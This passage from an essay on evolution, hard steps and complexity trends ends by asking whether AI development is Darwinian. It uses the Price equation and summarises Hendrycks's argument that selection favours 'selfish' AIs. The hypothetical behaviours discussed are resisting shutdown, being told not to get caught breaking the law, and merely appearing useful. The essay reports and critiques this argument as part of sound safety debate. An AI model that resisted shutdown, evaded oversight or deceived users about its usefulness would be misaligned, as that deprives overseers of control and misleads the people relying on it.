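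Octopuses are more distantly related to us. Our last common ancestor with them was probably a small marine worm with a very simple nervous system. An octopus has a large brain with layered structures, and a cluster of neurons in each arm that can control the arm by itself. It can still solve problems and use tools.

These cases count strongly against the idea that complex cognition was a single accident. They also partly avoid the observer selection effect. People had to find a clever lineage in their own past, but they would have existed whether or not crows and octopuses became clever. However, birds, mammals and octopuses all inherited neurons and complex cells from a common ancestor, so their intelligence doesn't show that either was likely to evolve.

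### One technological species

No crow or octopus has smelted metal or written anything down. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought the evolution of eyes was not at all improbable, since it had happened perhaps 40 times, but he saw intelligence capable of building a civilisation as quite different because it had appeared only once. Continents that were isolated for tens of millions of years give his view some support, because life on them evolved partly independently. Australia produced marsupial versions of the wolf and the mole, but nothing like a human.

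In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) question how special humans are. They point out that tool use, social learning, communication and a sense of self all exist in other animals, and that anthropologists have struggled to find any single trait that explains human technology. They suggest other species might have developed technology if humans hadn't done so first. Our ancestors may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction, and humans now occupy the niche that another technological species would need.

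Neanderthals are too closely related to us to count as a second, independent origin of intelligence, as Mills and colleagues partly acknowledge. They also mention that geologists might find it hard to recognise traces of an industrial species that lived hundreds of millions of years ago. This is a good reason not to treat human uniqueness as certain, but it is not evidence that any such species existed.

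Technological intelligence remains a single case, and because of the observer selection effect, that case gives little idea of how common such intelligence is.

### Carter's hard steps

We might learn something from when humans appeared that we can't learn from the fact that they did. In 1983 Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. He saw no reason why the time evolution usually needs to produce observers should be close to the time a star takes to burn its hydrogen. If evolution usually needed much less time, we would probably have appeared when the Earth was young. Carter therefore preferred the remaining possibility, that evolution usually needs far longer than a star lasts. In that case most planets never have observers, and the few that do get them before their star burns out, often rather late.

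A hard step is an evolutionary event whose expected waiting time far exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. Carter's example is a dice player who needs two sixes in a row. The player is likely to get them in hundreds of throws but unlikely to in only a dozen.

Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order. Step 1 happens at an average rate λ₁, step 2 at rate λ₂, and so on, and the planet stays habitable for a time T. Because each rate is tiny, the chance that a particular step happens within T is about λT. If order didn't matter, the chance of completing all the steps would be the product of these chances, λ₁T × λ₂T × … × λₙT. But n events can occur in n! different orders, all about equally likely, and only one is right. The probability of finishing by time T is therefore

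P ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × Tⁿ ÷ n!

If five steps each take 100 billion years on average, and the planet is habitable for 5.6 billion years, λT is 0.056 for each step. The probability is 0.056⁵ ÷ 120, or about one in 220 million. A planet that stayed habitable for twice as long would have 32 times the chance.

Now consider only the rare planets that succeed. A hard step is about equally likely to happen at any moment, so the successful dates resemble n points scattered at random along a line of length T. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps. No gap has any reason to be longer than the others on average, so each has an average length of T ÷ (n + 1), and the average date of the k-th step is

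kT ÷ (n + 1).

This formula doesn't include the rates. A step with an expected wait of 20 billion years would, on average, leave the same gap in the record of a successful planet as one with an expected wait of 20 trillion. We therefore couldn't work out how hard the steps were, even from a perfect fossil record.

Carter originally estimated one or two hard steps, because humans had used only about half of the available time. Climate scientists have since calculated that the warming Sun may make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in about a billion years, rather than five billion. That puts us much closer to the end of the available time, so in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) Carter raised his estimate to five steps, or six if life began on Mars.

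The table applies the formula to the Earth with n = 5 and T = 5.6 billion years, so the average gap is 0.93 billion years. The five steps are those that Mills and colleagues found to be the most popular candidates. The typical scatter is the standard deviation of each date in the model, and the actual dates are approximate. All times are in billions of years after the Earth formed.

| Step | Average date in the model | Typical scatter | Actual date |
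|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 0.93 | 0.8 | By 0.9 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 1.87 | 1.0 | By 2.2 to 2.4 |
| Complex cells with a nucleus | 2.80 | 1.1 | By 2.8 |
| Animals | 3.73 | 1.0 | About 4.0 |
| Humans | 4.67 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

The match is weak evidence because the scatter is about as large as the gaps, so the model would also fit much less regular histories. If life began 4.2 billion years ago, as the genetic estimate suggests, it appeared only 0.4 billion years after the Earth formed. A first hard step would come that early about 31 per cent of the time. Researchers have also had a lot of freedom in choosing which events count as steps. Carter's list of six includes sexual reproduction, which isn't among these five, and the two lists fit about equally well.

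The estimated number of hard steps also depends on the climate forecast. In some recent models, land plants survive for up to 1.9 billion more years. If those models are right, humans appeared about 71 per cent of the way through the habitable period, which suggests two or three hard steps.

### Windows that open late

Mills and colleagues propose instead that there may have been no hard steps, and that we arrived late because each important development had to wait until the Earth's environment allowed it. Carter had written that it was hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues reply that people who study the Earth's history can easily think of one, and their main example is oxygen.

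The early atmosphere contained almost no oxygen. It began to accumulate between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago and settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. Complex cells probably needed between 0.001 and 0.4 per cent of the present level to evolve. Animals may have needed 0.1 to 1 per cent, though this estimate is disputed. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need more than half of the present level, and a fire in the open air needs almost 88 per cent. The Earth was therefore unsuitable for people and industry for the first 91 per cent of its history.

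This makes our arrival look much less late. If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and will close in a billion years, we appeared 29 per cent of the way through it. That timing gives no reason to think any hard step remained after it opened.

The rival model also has to explain why the candidates for hard steps seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give several reasons why a likely event might leave a single trace:

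- Other examples may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils. Biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent structure for photosynthesis, an event that led to more than 500,000 species of land plants. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same within the last 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, and if they had lived a billion years ago we would probably never have heard of them.
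- The first lineage to evolve a trait may occupy the niche and leave no room for later ones. Early oxygen-producing bacteria could have outcompeted any others that were starting to evolve the same chemistry.
- A successful lineage may destroy the conditions that made its own origin possible. Life probably began without oxygen in the air, and by releasing oxygen it may have prevented any second origin.

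Carter had already considered the oxygen argument in 2007 and thought it moved the difficulty to explaining the rise of oxygen. Living things produced the oxygen, so geology alone did not cause the delay, and an unlikely biological step may still have been needed before oxygen could rise. Mills and colleagues answer that once photosynthesis had evolved, some models make the rise of oxygen only a matter of time. They accept that if the rise was itself improbable, there would still be hard steps, but geological ones, and that nobody knows how typical the Earth's mass, composition and orbit are among inhabited planets.

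The model by Mills and colleagues leaves Carter's coincidence partly unexplained. The Earth took about 4 billion years to fill its atmosphere with oxygen, but this could easily have taken 400 million years or 40 billion. It isn't obvious why the actual time should be so close to how long the Sun keeps the Earth habitable. Mills and colleagues suggest that the Earth may have been slow and that oxygen may build up faster on other planets. But the coincidence isn't very strong. If we were equally likely to arrive at any point in the habitable period, we had a one in five chance of arriving in the last fifth, as we did.

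Sandora (2019), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, also rejects the hard-steps model, partly on biological grounds, and finds that several accounts of how the atmosphere gained oxygen could explain why we arrived late. Mills and colleagues claim only that their model and Carter's both fit what we know so far, and that further research could distinguish between them.

Some of that research concerns the Earth's past. Biologists could look for signs that supposedly unique events happened more than once, or that the first occurrence blocked others. Geologists could measure more precisely the conditions each development required, including temperature, acidity, nutrients and oxygen, and work out when the Earth first met them. If complex cells appeared soon after the conditions for them did, they were probably not a hard step, whereas a delay of a billion years would make Carter's explanation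 more plausible.

Telescopes can test this more directly by studying the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of life should be rare even on Earth-like planets. If life starts easily but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step, many planets should have atmospheres like the early Earth's and very few should have oxygen-rich ones. If there are no hard steps, both kinds of atmosphere should be common, with the oxygen-rich ones on older planets, and planets that are old enough should often show signs of technology. Some of these planets could have life but no observers, so they would provide an unbiased sample, which the Earth can't.

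### What evolution's success means for engineers

Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that because unplanned evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers should be able to produce it too. Unlike evolution, engineers can look ahead and copy what already works. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this argument in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012).

Their main objection is the observer selection effect. People would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet even if it had evolved on only one planet in 10³⁰. In that case, engineers who simulated evolution on a computer might need about 10³⁰ runs to produce intelligence.

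The seriousness of the objection depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which is disputed. Suppose the universe has a trillion suitable planets, and intelligence evolves either on one in a thousand of them, producing a billion intelligent species, or on one in a billion, producing a thousand. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random member of all the observers who exist. Observers exist under both hypotheses, so our existence doesn't favour either. Under the self-indication assumption, we should also favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they contain, so our existence favours the one-in-a-thousand hypothesis by a million to one.

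The self-indication assumption would almost save the original argument, but it would also let a philosopher who had never used a telescope be nearly certain that the universe contains an enormous number of observers. Bostrom considers this a serious problem for the assumption.

Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that doesn't depend on settling the dispute. Convergent evolution in octopuses and crows suggests that complex cognition isn't extremely hard to evolve once there are animals with simple nervous systems. In Carter's model, hard steps also tend to be widely spaced, so the roughly 600 million years since the first animals are unlikely to contain many of them.

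Engineers may be able to skip the difficult steps. Natural selection can produce intelligence only after life has originated and complex cells have evolved, but someone building a computer does not have to repeat those steps. Intelligence could therefore be extremely rare in the universe and still be fairly easy for the few intelligent species to build.

On their analysis, the inference from evolution is weaker than Moravec thought but still has some value. It matters less as evidence about engineering than it did in 2012, because people can now examine what machines do. It also concerns only intelligence, so it doesn't settle whether an intelligent machine would be a digital mind.

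### Contingency against direction

The stepping-stone argument relies on both contingency and direction, which are in tension. If Gould was right, human brains are the result of a long series of accidents, and there is no reason to think they are the only possible kind of mind, so digital minds could be possible too. But most histories of life would then have produced no one capable of building digital minds, which makes it hard to say that evolution was heading towards minds.

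If Conway Morris was right, natural selection was a fairly reliable way to produce intelligence, and the direction claim is much easier to defend. Minds might also turn out to be more alike than people expect. The writer Kevin Kelly has predicted that AI will produce "artificial aliens" that think in ways humans can't. Solé and Seoane doubt that the range of possible minds is so wide. They point out that in neural networks trained to recognise objects, some units respond much like neurons in the human visual system, although nobody designed them to match. They suspect that brains and machines settle on similar solutions because the images they process share the same structure.

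Contingency also gives the case for digital minds less support than it first appears to. Even if humans became intelligent by luck, there may be no other way for intelligence to arise. The best evidence of another way would be a machine that had become intelligent through it.

The two claims could both be true of different stages of evolution. Complex cells may have been a lucky accident, but once animals existed, some of them were likely to become clever. The evidence from birds and octopuses fits this view well. However, it supports only a tendency that begins after some possibly very rare events and may stop short of technology, which is much less than Sutton's history of the universe requires.

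## Whether evolution has a direction

Three billion years ago the most complex living things were single cells. Today they include oak trees, octopuses and people, so hardly anyone disputes that the maximum complexity of life has risen. A stronger claim is that evolution is biased towards complexity, meaning lineages become more complex more often than they become simpler. Teilhard de Chardin believed something stronger still, that evolution aims at complexity.

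The claim that evolution has a direction requires at least a bias in favour of intelligence. The sequence from bacteria through fish and apes to humans, which supporters usually cite, is only one case of increasing complexity, as the biologist Daniel McShea points out in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* (1996). Other lineages may have lost as much complexity as ours gained.

### Gould's drunkard

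Stephen Jay Gould argued in his book *Full House* (1996) that the maximum complexity of life would have risen even if evolution had no bias toward complexity. Life began near a lower limit, since anything much simpler than the first cells could not have fed itself and reproduced. Lineages could therefore become much more complex but almost no simpler. Gould compared this to a drunk staggering along the pavement between the wall of a bar and the gutter. Each stagger is random, but he can't go through the wall, so he eventually falls into the gutter.

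Suppose 1,000 lineages start at level 0, the simplest possible organism. At each step a lineage has an equal chance of moving up or down one level, except that a lineage at level 0 stays there instead of moving down. After one step, about 500 lineages are at level 0 and 500 at level 1. After two steps, about 500 are at level 0, 250 at level 1 and 250 at level 2. The table continues the calculation. Its last column gives the highest level that at least one of the 1,000 lineages should be at or above at that moment.

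| Steps | Most common level | Share at level 0 | Average level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 38% | 1.2 | 4 |
| 16 | 0 | 20% | 2.7 | 12 |
| 64 | 0 | 10% | 5.9 | 26 |
| 256 | 0 | 5% | 12.3 | 52 |

The maximum rises from 4 to 52 and the average rises too, but the most common level stays at 0. A lineage at level 52 must have moved up 52 more times than it moved down, so its members could look back on a long climb even though a coin toss decided each step.

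Maximum complexity can rise even when evolution is biased against complexity. If lineages have a 40 per cent chance of moving up a level and a 60 per cent chance of moving down, they settle until a third are at level 0 and each level holds two-thirds as many as the one below it. About one lineage in 1,000 is then at level 17 or higher, and about one in a million is at level 34 or higher. If 1,000 lineages branched into a million, the maximum would therefore double, even though most changes made organisms simpler.

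Gould concluded that complex organisms arose as a side effect of life spreading out from a simple start, and that bacteria had been the most common form of life throughout. His argument shows that a rise in maximum complexity is not evidence of a bias toward complexity, but it doesn't rule out such a bias, which would also have raised the maximum.

### Passive and driven trends

McShea calls a trend like the one in the table "passive". In a driven trend, by contrast, increases outnumber decreases across the whole group. Biologists can distinguish the two in several ways.

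One test is to look at the simplest members of the group. If they too become more complex over time, something is probably driving the whole group towards complexity. If they don't, the trend could still be weakly driven, since a weak drive can leave some lineages simple. *Evolutionary Trends*, an introduction to the subject, adds that the minimum complexity can also rise because the simpler groups happen to die out.

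Another test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts increases and decreases in complexity. The ancestors must be well above the lower limit, because in either kind of trend the descendants of a very simple organism will probably be more complex than it was. A third test uses a subgroup far from the limit. In a driven trend, the subgroup's distribution should be skewed in the same way as the whole group's, but in a passive trend it need not be. *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (Wang, 2001) uses this idea to divide a single trend into passive and driven parts, so a trend doesn't have to be entirely one or the other.

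Before applying such tests, McShea defined complexity as the number of different parts or interactions in a system, whether or not they do anything useful. By this standard a wrecked car is as complex as a working one. The definition keeps researchers from simply ranking animals by their resemblance to humans. It also gives four kinds of complexity, because one can count either parts or interactions, and for each can count either the types or the nested levels. A trilobite might have fewer kinds of parts than a human but more interactions among them, so McShea doubted that anyone could say which was more complex overall.

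He then reviewed the evidence for animals:

- Free-living aquatic arthropods, the group that includes crabs and trilobites, evolved more kinds of legs during roughly the first half of the past 540 million years. The minimum rose for a time as well, which suggests a driven trend. Then the average and the maximum both levelled off.
- The bones of the spine are much alike in most fish and vary a great deal in mammals. But the minimum hardly changed, and McShea found no bias when he compared ancestors with descendants, which suggests a passive trend.
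- In ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid with coiled shells, the seams in the shell became more intricately folded over the first half of the group's history. The average then fell slightly. The researchers who measured this thought the trend was passive.
- Corals became less likely to live in colonies, so by that measure they lost complexity.

For animals as a whole, the only usable measure was the number of cell types. Its maximum rose early on while its minimum stayed the same, which fits either kind of trend. The human figures were also probably too high, because researchers have studied human cells much more closely than other animals' cells. McShea concluded that the evidence supported only "an emphatic agnosticism". Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, argued that complexity does tend to increase in evolution, but most plausibly through a passive trend.

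*Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (Dera, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some of the bias may run the other way, towards simpler bodies. Dera and colleagues compared the outlines of 839 living species, from bacteria to trees, with 15,389 artificial shapes. The living species took up only about 0.04 per cent of the range that the artificial shapes covered. Highly irregular forms, such as a small dense body with very long, thin extensions, were rare or missing. Physics explains part of this, since long, thin limbs break. But Dera and colleagues also cite models in which random mutations tend to make complex bodies simpler, because a complex body depends on more precise instructions. They think the maximum can still rise despite this bias, for the same reason that it can in the walk with a 60 per cent chance of moving down.

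### Complexity that selection did not favour

McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon later described a source of complexity that needs neither a lower limit nor natural selection. They call it the zero-force evolutionary law. The pickets in a new picket fence all look the same. A few years later, one is chipped, another has faded and a third has warped, because random events affected each picket separately.

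The same should happen to the parts of an organism. Suppose two vertebrae start out identical, and in each generation the length of each changes by a random amount that averages zero and has a variance of s². After t generations the expected square of the difference between them is

2s²t,

which keeps growing. In McShea's sense of the word, the spine is becoming more complex.

The law describes a real tendency, but it applies only where selection and other constraints don't oppose it, and they often do. For example, selection would work against a horse whose left legs became longer than its right, because it would run badly. We therefore can't infer from the law what has happened in actual lineages. An old fence also counts as more complex than a new one under the law, so the law gives no reason to expect brains to evolve.

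Gene duplication can also make organisms more complex without benefiting them. If a gene that does two jobs is accidentally duplicated, one copy may lose the ability to do the first job and the other the ability to do the second. The organism then needs two genes to do what one did before. Michael Lynch, an evolutionary geneticist, thinks such changes explain much of the complexity of organisms like us. In small populations, luck has more influence relative to selection on which variants survive, so slightly harmful complications can build up. *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025) quotes at length from a 2025 article in which Lynch noted that complex cells have more elaborate machinery for making proteins than bacteria do, but don't make them faster or more accurately.

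If Lynch is right, complexity has often increased because selection was too weak to prevent it. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* suggests that animal behaviour could become more complicated in a similar way, though it acknowledges that the evidence so far is limited.

Selection can also favour simplicity. Tapeworms have lost their digestive system and many of their sense organs, since they live surrounded by food that another animal has digested. *The evolution of universal adaptations of life is driven by universal properties* reports that some salmon parasites have lost their entire mitochondrial genome. Parasites are a large share of all species, so these are not rare exceptions. The same paper points out that bacteria have survived every mass extinction. But Lynch probably goes too far when he says that complexity has grown in only a small number of lineages. The biologist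 Jerry Coyne, who otherwise agrees with him, replies on Why Evolution Is True that most multicellular organisms are more complex than their ancestors.

### The law of increasing functional information

The most ambitious recent case for a direction comes from a group led by the astrobiologist Michael Wong and the mineralogist Robert Hazen. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) proposes, as a new law of nature, that a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions.

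Functional information measures how rare it is for a configuration to do a job well. If F is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform the function at least as well as the one in question, then

I = −log₂ F,

measured in bits. An RNA chain of ten nucleotides has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. If only one of them can speed up a certain reaction to a certain degree, its functional information is 20 bits, the most that a chain of that length can have. If 1,024 of them can do it equally well, the figure is 10 bits. If every sequence can, it is zero.

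For QT45, the self-copying ribozyme, the estimate of 9.5 suitable sequences in every 10¹⁷ gives about 53 bits of functional information, out of a possible 90 for a chain of its length. But other types of RNA might copy RNA just as well. If including them made working sequences ten times as common, the figure for copying RNA would fall by 3.3 bits. Nobody can therefore calculate functional information exactly without knowing about every untried configuration.

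Wong and colleagues apply the law to much more than life. Stars fuse light elements into heavier ones, and the stable elements persist. The oldest minerals in the universe were of about 20 kinds, and Earth now has more than 5,900. Wong and colleagues count stability as a function, so they treat the minerals that last as having been selected. Carnegie Science reports that Wong has even used cocktails as an example, because bartenders try many combinations of ingredients and keep the ones that taste good.

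The law's breadth is also its main weakness. Suppose the set of possible configurations stays the same and selection keeps those that perform a function better. Fewer configurations can match the higher standard, so F falls and functional information rises. This follows from the definition of functional information. To learn something about nature, we would need to know which functions selection will favour and how long performance will keep improving, but the law specifies neither.

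Wong and colleagues accept that functional information can't yet be calculated for most complex systems. Lynch made this a central complaint, saying that anyone confident enough to propose a new law of evolution should have supplied a method and data. He also said the law "fails to even provide useful definitions of function and information". That criticism is partly unfair, because the formula is clear once someone has chosen a function. It is stronger when applied to the choice of function. Wong and colleagues say that an organism can lose functions while the functional information of whatever selection still favours goes up. The functions a tapeworm has lost would then not be evidence against the law, but it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

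The ecologist Meredith Root-Bernstein objected that the proposal ignored how widespread simple organisms are. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, answered that the law allows simple things to persist. They added that bacteria look simple partly because we view each cell in isolation, when most live in communities that share nutrients and divide tasks. They also wrote that the functional information of the whole biosphere has clearly increased over 4 billion years. That is plausible, but nobody has calculated the biosphere's functional information.

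They have suggested one test. Sunlight breaks down methane in the atmosphere of Saturn's moon Titan, releasing hydrogen. If graphene, a form of carbon that traps hydrogen well, had formed on the surface, it might help rebuild the methane and so keep the cycle going. NASA's *Dragonfly* mission could look for it. Finding graphene would be interesting but not decisive. Chemists have grown it from acetylene, which is also present on Titan, so it might form there through ordinary chemistry whether or not it kept any cycle going.

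Hazen and Wong made their case to a wider public in *Time's Second Arrow*, published in February 2026. In *This New Theory Upends 150 Years of Established Science*, they say that their law helps to predict how minerals, life and technology evolve. The Publishers Weekly reviewer of *Time's Second Arrow* (2026) found the idea provocative but thought they struggled to show that it could explain or predict anything.

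Some supporters of the law draw broader conclusions from it than the scientists who proposed it do. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems* presents it as evidence that life progresses towards greater integration and information processing, including cognition. Wong and colleagues told Root-Bernstein that they had never called humans better examples of evolution than anything else, and that they attached no objective moral value to having more functional information.

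### Energy rate density

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson prefers to measure energy rate density, the amount of energy that passes through a system per unit of time and mass (Chaisson 2014, *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*). The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and has a mass of about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, so its energy rate density is about 0.0002 watts per kilogram. A human brain uses about 20 watts and weighs about 1.3 kilograms, which gives about 15 watts per kilogram, some 75,000 times the Sun's rate. The table gives Chaisson's approximate values, converted to watts per kilogram.

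| System | Energy rate density |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00005 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants | 0.09 |
| Animals | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Modern human society | 50 |

The ranking roughly matches the order in which such systems appeared. Chaisson thinks this is because systems that use energy in the best amounts tend to survive and others don't. He regards information as too hard to define and even harder to measure. Counting genes does no better, since an apple has about 57,000 and a human about 22,300. Physicists do know how to measure energy and mass.

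Energy rate density is easy to measure but can be a poor guide to complexity. A two-kilowatt kettle that weighs two kilograms when full has an energy rate density of 1,000 watts per kilogram, more than 60 times that of a brain. Chaisson can reply that he would expect high values for machines because they are products of cultural evolution, which followed biological evolution. That would explain why an engine has a higher value than a horse, but few people would call a kettle more complex than a brain.

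Another problem is that the value for society divides the energy that people and their machines use by the mass of the people alone. Buildings, roads and machines weigh roughly a trillion tonnes, and including them would lower the value to about 0.02 watts per kilogram, which is less than the value for a plant.

Wong and colleagues think Chaisson has found something real, but that energy is only part of it. They argue that living things process information to gain access to new sources of energy, then use that energy to process more information. Chaisson suspects that information is itself a kind of energy. Neither side claims the process has a goal, and Chaisson writes that his arrow of time points at "nothing particular in space, and certainly not humanity".

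### Intelligence and the next step

None of these trends is specific to intelligence. Arthropods can evolve new kinds of legs, and mammals more varied spines, without becoming more intelligent. Functional information can rise for any function that selection favours, including clinging to a gut wall. Energy rate density can even fall as a machine improves. A new computer that did the same work as an old one on half the power, and weighed the same, would have half the energy rate density.

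The closest candidate, which McShea attributes to the biologist Francisco Ayala, is the ability to obtain and process information about the environment. Its maximum has certainly risen, since the first cells had no nervous systems. But this ability also started near a lower limit, so Gould's argument applies to it. The clever birds and octopuses show that it has increased several times, but showing a bias toward increase would also require counting the lineages in which it declined, such as tapeworms. McShea expected both the human brain and the branching tentacles of fan worms to be extraordinarily complex in some sense, but saw no way to compare the two.

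Even a well-established trend would be a weak basis for a forecast. If the trend is passive, maximum complexity will probably keep rising as long as lineages keep multiplying and don't reach an upper limit. But the most complex lineage today is as likely to become simpler as more complex, so we can't use the trend to predict what will follow humans. If the trend is driven, it lasts only as long as whatever drives it. The variety of arthropod legs stopped increasing long ago, and the ammonoids, with their intricate shells, are extinct.

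A forecast about computers also needs a reason to think that the cause of the trend in living things will act on machines. Gould's lower limit doesn't provide one, because it explains a trend only when changes are random, and engineers don't change their designs at random. Selection for function might provide one, if computers and programs undergo it.

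## Whether AI development is Darwinian evolution

When an AI company releases a better model, customers move to it, the company retires the old one, and rivals imitate whatever seems to have worked. This looks a lot like natural selection. If it is, the process that produced humans is now producing machines, and digital minds are a natural continuation of life in a literal sense.

### Copies, variants and offspring

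A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights can copy them exactly, and a company may run thousands of copies at once. Heredity is then perfect, but selection also requires variation, which identical copies lack. Variation arises when people adjust a model for a particular customer, merge two models or train a new one.

It isn't obvious what should count as an AI model's offspring. If every running copy does, a popular model has an enormous number of offspring that are all alike. If only the next version does, the offspring differs from its parent, but there may be only one. Engineers may also train the next version from scratch, so that it inherits none of its parent's weights. It still resembles the older model, because the same people reuse much of the design, data and training methods.

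Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest looking at the parts around the model as well. An AI agent, a system that carries out many-step tasks by itself, also has instructions, stored memories, tools and small add-on files that adjust the model's behaviour. Any of these could pass to another agent. Rana and Singh want developers to record the descent of all of them, much like a pedigree, so that an inspector can ask, "Can this system become a lineage?"

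Scholars also disagree about whether evolution requires offspring. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* presents simulations to support the view that it does not. The argument relies on defining natural selection broadly, as any change in a population's mix of variants that results from how they fare in their environment. By that definition, a beach where soft pebbles wear away faster than hard ones would seem to be evolving. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* takes the much stricter view that computers cannot evolve to succeed us unless they learn to copy themselves without human help. The essay also describes a meeting at which Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two founders of AI research, argued that computers would succeed us.

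Samuel Butler's example of clover, which relies on bumblebees for pollination, is a good answer to the stricter view because it shows that needing outside help to reproduce doesn't rule out evolution. Unlike the bees, though, AI engineers plan what the next generation will be like.

### Selection and redesign in the Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, divides any change in a population's average into two parts. One part comes from selection, because some members leave more successors than others. The other comes from transmission, because successors differ from the members they descend from. Let z be a member's value for some trait, w the number of successors it leaves, Δz the difference between its successors' average value and its own, and W the average of w. Then

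change in average z = Cov(w, z) ÷ W + E(w × Δz) ÷ W.

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when members with more of the trait leave more successors. E is the average over all members, and multiplying by w gives more weight to those with more successors.

In a hypothetical town, 100 offices use an AI assistant. Fifty use model A, which completes 40 per cent of its tasks, and fifty use model B, which completes 60 per cent. Over the next year ten offices switch from A to B. That leaves A with 40 offices, or 0.8 successors for each original office, and B with 60, or 1.2. Meanwhile both makers redesign their models and replace the old versions.

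| | Model A | Model B | All offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed at the start | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Offices at the start | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Offices a year later | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Gain from redesign | 15 points | 10 points | 12 points |
| Tasks completed a year later | 55% | 70% | 64% |

Without any redesign, switching alone would have raised the average from 50 to 52 per cent, so the selection term is 2 points. The transmission term is (0.8 × 15 + 1.2 × 10) ÷ 2, or 12 points, so deliberate redesign accounts for about 86 per cent of the 14-point improvement. The microbes' descendants, by contrast, inherited the digestion variant unchanged, so the transmission term was zero and selection produced the whole change.

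The division depends on what we count as the population. Model B's makers may have gained their ten points by training 50 trial versions and keeping the best. If so, the gain came from selection among those versions, and applying the equation to them would show this. But engineers made the versions and chose the test, so this is still the kind of selection a breeder does.

### The argument that selection will favour selfish AIs

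The current debate began with Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are right, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

He used "selfish" to mean behaving in ways that spread one's own information at the expense of others, whether or not one intends to. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, and so is an AI that puts people out of work without knowing what a person is. Power looms also put people out of work, so the word covers some things that are less alarming than "selfish" suggests.

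Hendrycks gave several examples of how selfish traits could spread without anyone wanting them. If switching off one AI would disrupt a company's daily work and another is easy to switch off, the first is more likely to survive. If one firm tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has more options, so it may earn more, and other firms may copy it. An AI that only appears useful can also spread, as long as its users can't tell the difference.

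Evolution sometimes produces altruism, mostly towards relatives or towards others who can return the favour. Hendrycks thought neither kind would protect us, because AIs would not be our relatives and would have little to gain from our help once they could do everything better than we can.

He deliberately ignored the distinction between natural selection and a breeder's choices. A manager who has to match a competitor's product isn't free to select whatever is safest. On this view, he wrote, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

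The Price equation helps show where this argument is strong. In an appendix, Hendrycks gave more precise conditions for evolution by natural selection, one of which is that successors retain their differences "without developmental bias". That condition fails in the town's offices, because redesign systematically raises task scores. Selection still acts on the scores, but it accounts for only a small part of their rise.

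But the equation deals with one trait at a time, and engineers improving task scores may ignore how hard a model is to switch off. The transmission term for that trait could then be close to zero. If selection made models two points harder to switch off each year, they would be 20 points harder to switch off after a decade. If engineers noticed and took away three points a year, the difficulty would fall instead. Hendrycks's case is therefore most convincing for harmful traits that help an AI spread and that its makers overlook or cannot measure.

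### Domesticated or feral

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the basic conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. They rely on Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a population can be more or less Darwinian. The degree depends on factors such as how faithfully its members copy themselves, whether small changes usually make small differences to success, and whether success reflects a member's own features or just luck. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they multiply but don't mutate.

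AI models are also far from the typical case of Darwinian evolution. Companies adopt useful ideas from one another, so lines of descent merge as well as branch. Bacteria also swap genes, but AI developers borrow much more freely. Engineers can change a whole design at once, whereas most biological evolution proceeds by small steps. Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. People have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and they then choose which results to keep.

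They compare AI with domesticated animals. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, so house cats only partly qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. Dog breeders have often favoured meek and obedient animals, and a dog that attacks people may never have puppies. Such breeding meets every basic condition for natural selection, yet it produces the opposite of selfishness.

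Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He uses a broad meaning, which includes a farmer choosing a bull to breed, to show that AIs undergo natural selection. He then predicts that AIs will be selfish based on what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. This criticism is fair, and it shifts the disagreement to how much freedom AI developers have to choose which traits they select for when they compete with one another.

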